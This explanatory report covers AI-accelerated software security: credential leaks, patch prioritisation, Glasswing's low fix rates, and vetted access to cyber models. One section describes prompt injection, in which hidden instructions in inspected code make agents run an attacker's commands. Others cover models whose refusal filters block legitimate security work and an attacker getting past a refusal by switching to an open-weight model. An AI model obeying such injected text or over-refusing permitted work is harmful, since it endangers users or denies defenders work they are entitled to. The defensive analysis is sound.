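An organisation that accidentally publishes a password should replace it before tidying the repository, because the password still works after the file is deleted. Replacing it closes the only route an attacker can use without a flaw or exploit. GitHub blocks some credentials from being published, but it misses many kinds.

It is safer not to have long-lived passwords at all. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends that programs prove their identity each time they need access and receive a token that soon expires. Half of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan had been public for more than two years. One-hour tokens would have expired long before the company tested them.

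In May 2026, GitHub tightened security on npm, the main online collection of JavaScript components, after a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used npm tokens that bypassed the second login check. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that GitHub cancelled those tokens, added a step in which a developer approves each release by hand, and urged projects to use much shorter-lived tokens for automatic releases.

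Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who is inside a system, because the attacker can steal a fresh token and use it within minutes. Agents work fast enough to make this a realistic problem.

### Private settings and hidden login pages

Keeping settings in a private store, apart from the code, makes it harder to plan an attack. A firm can then publish its invoicing program without revealing its database addresses or the names of its security products. The repository that the CISA contractor left open shows how much an attacker could otherwise learn. But keeping settings private wouldn't have hidden anyone from the PaperCut attacker, who found likely victims through an internet scanning service.

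Organisations can hide some systems from such scans. Czarniak recommends putting administrators' login pages behind a service that first checks who the visitor is and which device they are using. An outsider's agent then can't reach those pages to try an exploit. This would not protect the page for old invoices, because customers need to be able to reach it.

### Fewer dependencies

Every dependency adds code that may contain flaws, and an attacker may take over its maintainers' accounts. In May 2026 attackers got into Laravel Lang, a project that supplies translations for a popular PHP framework, and added a program that steals information from the computers it runs on. Cimpanu reports that they compromised more than 100 past versions. A firm that needed only a few translated phrases could have avoided this risk by writing them itself.

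Removing a component prevents attacks on it at the earliest step, since nobody can exploit code that isn't there. It can backfire if developers replace a well-tested component with hastily written code of their own. AI coding tools make such replacements easier to write, but they can also add bad dependencies. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that the tools sometimes recommend old, vulnerable components as the secure choice, or components that don't exist. Attackers have published malicious packages under some of the invented names.

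Czarniak proposes bringing in all outside components through one internal store that checks them first. This should keep out components with known problems, but a newly altered version may still get through.

### Faster patching, in the right order

The PaperCut attacker downloaded the patch four days after its release. Organisations that had already installed it were presumably safe from that campaign, but not from the people who had exploited the flaws before the patch existed. Users of Drupal, a program for running websites, had even less time in May 2026, when attacks began two days after its developers released a fix.

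Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that telling organisations to "patch faster" has limited benefits. Faster patching can't help with a flaw that has no patch, and an organisation that installs every new version immediately will install malicious versions just as quickly.

Few organisations can install everything at once, so they have to decide what comes first. Czarniak suggests a score out of 100, with weights that each organisation can change:

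*Score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure + 0.4 × threat*

Severity is the flaw's standard rating out of ten, multiplied by ten. Exposure is 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data, and 25 for an internal system with no sensitive data. Threat is 100 if relevant attackers already use the flaw, 75 if a proof of concept exists or AI agents can easily exploit that type of flaw, and 25 if an exploit would be theoretical and very complex.

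Suppose the invoice flaw has a severity of 6.5 and is easy for an agent to exploit. On a public server, it scores 13 + 40 + 30 = 83. A flaw with a severity of 9.8 on an internal test machine, with only a theoretical exploit, scores 19.6 + 10 + 10 = 39.6. The firm should fix the invoice flaw first, even though its severity is much lower. This fits Shaikh's finding that agents triggered flaws about equally often regardless of severity.

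The threat part of the score may become less useful as agents improve. If they can easily exploit most types of flaw, nearly every flaw will score at least 75 for threat, and the order will depend mainly on exposure.

### Limiting what one flaw can reach

An organisation that uses layered protection assumes that some attacks will succeed. It divides its network into zones, gives each program only the access it needs, requires a second proof of identity at login, and keeps records that reveal unusual activity. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic recommends basic controls like these because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

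The PaperCut campaign offers some support because few of the break-ins led to full control of a network. However, the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in.

The Firefox experiments are a clearer example of how layers of defense make an attack harder. Claude Opus 4.6's exploits worked only without the browser's sandbox. A stronger model had to combine four flaws to get past a browser's barriers; without them, one would have been enough.

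Layers help much less when the flawed program has a legitimate reason to hold the data. The invoicing program needs access to every customer's invoices, so dividing up the network won't stop it from sending them to the wrong customer. The firm would have to notice that one account was opening hundreds of files and block that account.

### Searching with the same tools

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that supports the security of shared code, helped produce two guides in 2026. In the May guide, Aniszczyk and colleagues write that "fixes are more important than findings". They ask anyone who reports a flaw to include a proposed patch and a test that would catch the flaw if it came back. They also advise maintainers to publish a list of the threats they worry about and the set-ups they don't support, so that outsiders send fewer irrelevant reports. Attackers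 could read this list too, but it may save maintainers a lot of time.

The October guide covers the whole process from search to release. In announcing it, OpenSSF (2026) recommends searching for flaws and confirming them in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws. It also advises developers to repeat the search until new runs find nothing useful, to start without waiting for access to the best model, and to write an automatic test for every flaw they repair.

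The advice about AI-written patches is stricter. OpenSSF wants both automatic tests and a human reviewer to check each patch before a project accepts it, because these patches often fix a symptom without fixing the cause, or break nearby code. The PHP project's incomplete October fix shows the harm a faulty patch can do, whoever writes it.

### Does finding flaws first help if repair is slow?

The CNCF (2026), a foundation that looks after widely used open-source server software, divides the work of finding and fixing weaknesses into four stages: scanning, checking the results, writing and releasing fixes, and getting users to install them. AI has sped up scanning far more than the other three stages.

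Project Glasswing is the largest test of whether defenders can benefit from searching for flaws before attackers do. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations before any public release. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) names three of the recipients. By July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and it doesn't show how many they repaired.

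VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects were marked as fixed by 2 November, 15 more than in September. This comparison makes the fix rate look too low, because most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone, and the 217 are only the fixes in its public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 fixes, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE records to the company.

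Maintainers have patched disappointingly few of the flaws that Anthropic reported. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones, or 14%, and the company expected many more patches soon. By November, they had patched about 12% of all reported flaws. This figure includes minor flaws, so the two aren't fully comparable, but they don't suggest that repair is catching up. When Anthropic announced a wider security programme in October, it admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic (2026)).

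Finding flaws can increase the risk, even though the flaws already existed. Many minor reports can delay the repair of a dangerous flaw, and each published fix opens a patch gap, during which attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix before slower users update.

Leaving flaws undisclosed is not safe either. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, more than a fifth of those it had made public, and believes that flaws left waiting are more likely to be found and fixed by someone else. If other defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records, and takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. But the number would also be low if fixes had arrived in time, so it is consistent with either view.

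Searching for flaws before attackers do helps most when the code's owners can fix it themselves. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own code.

In October Anthropic began offering volunteer projects free scans whose results go straight to the maintainers without human review. The service is for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page. Curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Its maintainers had decided on 25 of them, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Other projects may get more useful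 results, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked open-source programs, but curl's maintainers still had to check the reports.

### Agents that read hostile code

Defenders take on a new risk when they ask an agent to inspect code written by strangers. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, an institute that studies the effects of AI, showed that instructions hidden in the inspected material could make popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish the text they should examine from the instructions they should follow.

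AI Now concludes that changes to the model can't fix this, and that human approval isn't enough because tired or hurried people approve things without reading them properly. It advises against using agents for cyber defence in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. However, the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible, and giving up agents would leave defenders with slower tools than their attackers have.

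Czarniak and OpenSSF recommend isolation instead. The agent runs in a closed environment with no access to sensitive data, and its temporary token works only for the project under review. Hostile code that takes control of the agent can then do little harm. Isolation protects the computer but not the agent's conclusions, since hidden instructions in the code could still lead the agent to ignore a flaw. When a clean result matters, someone should confirm it with a conventional scanner or another method that doesn't follow instructions in the code.

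### Refusals and monitoring

AI companies can interrupt an attack at any step that depends on their models. They train models to refuse harmful requests, add separate filters that block such requests, and watch for customers who misuse the service. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its public models block most security work, including some legitimate work.

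Anthropic tested the filters on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 hacking tasks, at different levels of access:

| Access | Permitted work | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Ordinary use | 50 |
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team | The above, plus authorised break-in tests | 0 |

The Hacker News reports that the model completed 34 tasks at the Red Team level, the same number as with no filters. The test shows that the filters recognise this kind of request, but not how well they work against a determined attacker. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, yet had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview.

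Monitoring can catch what the filters miss. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign this way, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

### What vetted access costs researchers

Security researchers often need the same help as attackers, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted professionals in October 2026. The new programme has a Defense level, a Red Team level and a third level with the fewest restrictions, for a small number of organisations that test safety systems. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. At the end of April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about security tools.

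People outside these programmes lose time to false alarms. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes a filter stopping his work mid-session and a weaker model taking over. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. He applied for access that day and got it. AppSec Santa describes a block in the morning and an approval in the afternoon. Both accounts come from successful applicants, so they don't show how many applicants the company rejects.

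Anthropic says independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and people who hunt flaws for rewards can apply as individuals, but only for Defense access. That level still blocked nearly all the tasks in Anthropic's test, so a freelance tester with a client's permission to attempt a break-in may have to use another company's model.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes a programme in which members accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. In July, Anthropic required members to let it retain their data (Anthropic). Czarniak instead advises organisations to insist that AI companies keep no data, so that private code and newly found flaws never become training material. Anthropic needs records to investigate misuse, but those records may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

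One compromise is to give users the model's results but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model works in the background and the user receives only a suggested patch or a security alert. The user can't ask the model to write an exploit. This suits a company that wants its own code repaired, but not a researcher who needs to explore an unfamiliar problem.

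### The limit set by open-weight models

Refusals, monitoring and vetting depend on the developer controlling the model, so they don't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model privately. When Claude Fable refused to look for the flaw in Madhavapeddy's code, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for it instead. The PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model.

Restricted release can therefore give defenders a head start, but not lasting protection. When Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, it warned that other developers might release similar models without safeguards. It also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. That is a sensible use of the head start, because the fixes will remain in place when attackers get a better model.

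Refusals still have some value after that point, because an attacker has to find a suitable open-weight model, run it or pay someone else to, and accept weaker results if the best models are closed. This may deter beginners more than organised groups.

### Laws and public money

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

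These reports can help authorities warn other users after the first attacks. They don't help with flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and even a 24-hour wait is longer than the PaperCut attacker took to go from the patch to a mass campaign. The reports also put details of unfixed flaws in one system. Dozens of security experts criticised this in an open letter in 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. The final version lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases.

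Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to tell a component's maintainers about any flaw they find in it and share any fix they have written. This could spare volunteers some of the repair work. But Aniszczyk and colleagues expect the fines and short deadlines to lead some companies to make their own repaired copies of open-source projects. Each copy would need its own maintenance, and users might not know which one had the latest fixes.

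Governments can also pay for repairs directly. Since 2022, Germany has funded open-source maintenance, including work on curl and PHP, through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. Private companies contribute too. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, though credits don't pay a maintainer's wages. Dell, HP and Lenovo have each pledged $100,000 a year to a service that distributes updates for Linux hardware.

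Checking reports costs fairly little by comparison. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each report takes a developer one to eight hours to check, so the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November would take about 5,000 to 41,000 hours. The higher figure is about 23 years of full-time work for one person, or a few million dollars in salaries. Writing and testing the fixes would cost more, and much of the work has to go to the few people who know each project well. Funding can let them spend more time on it, but training others to help takes longer.
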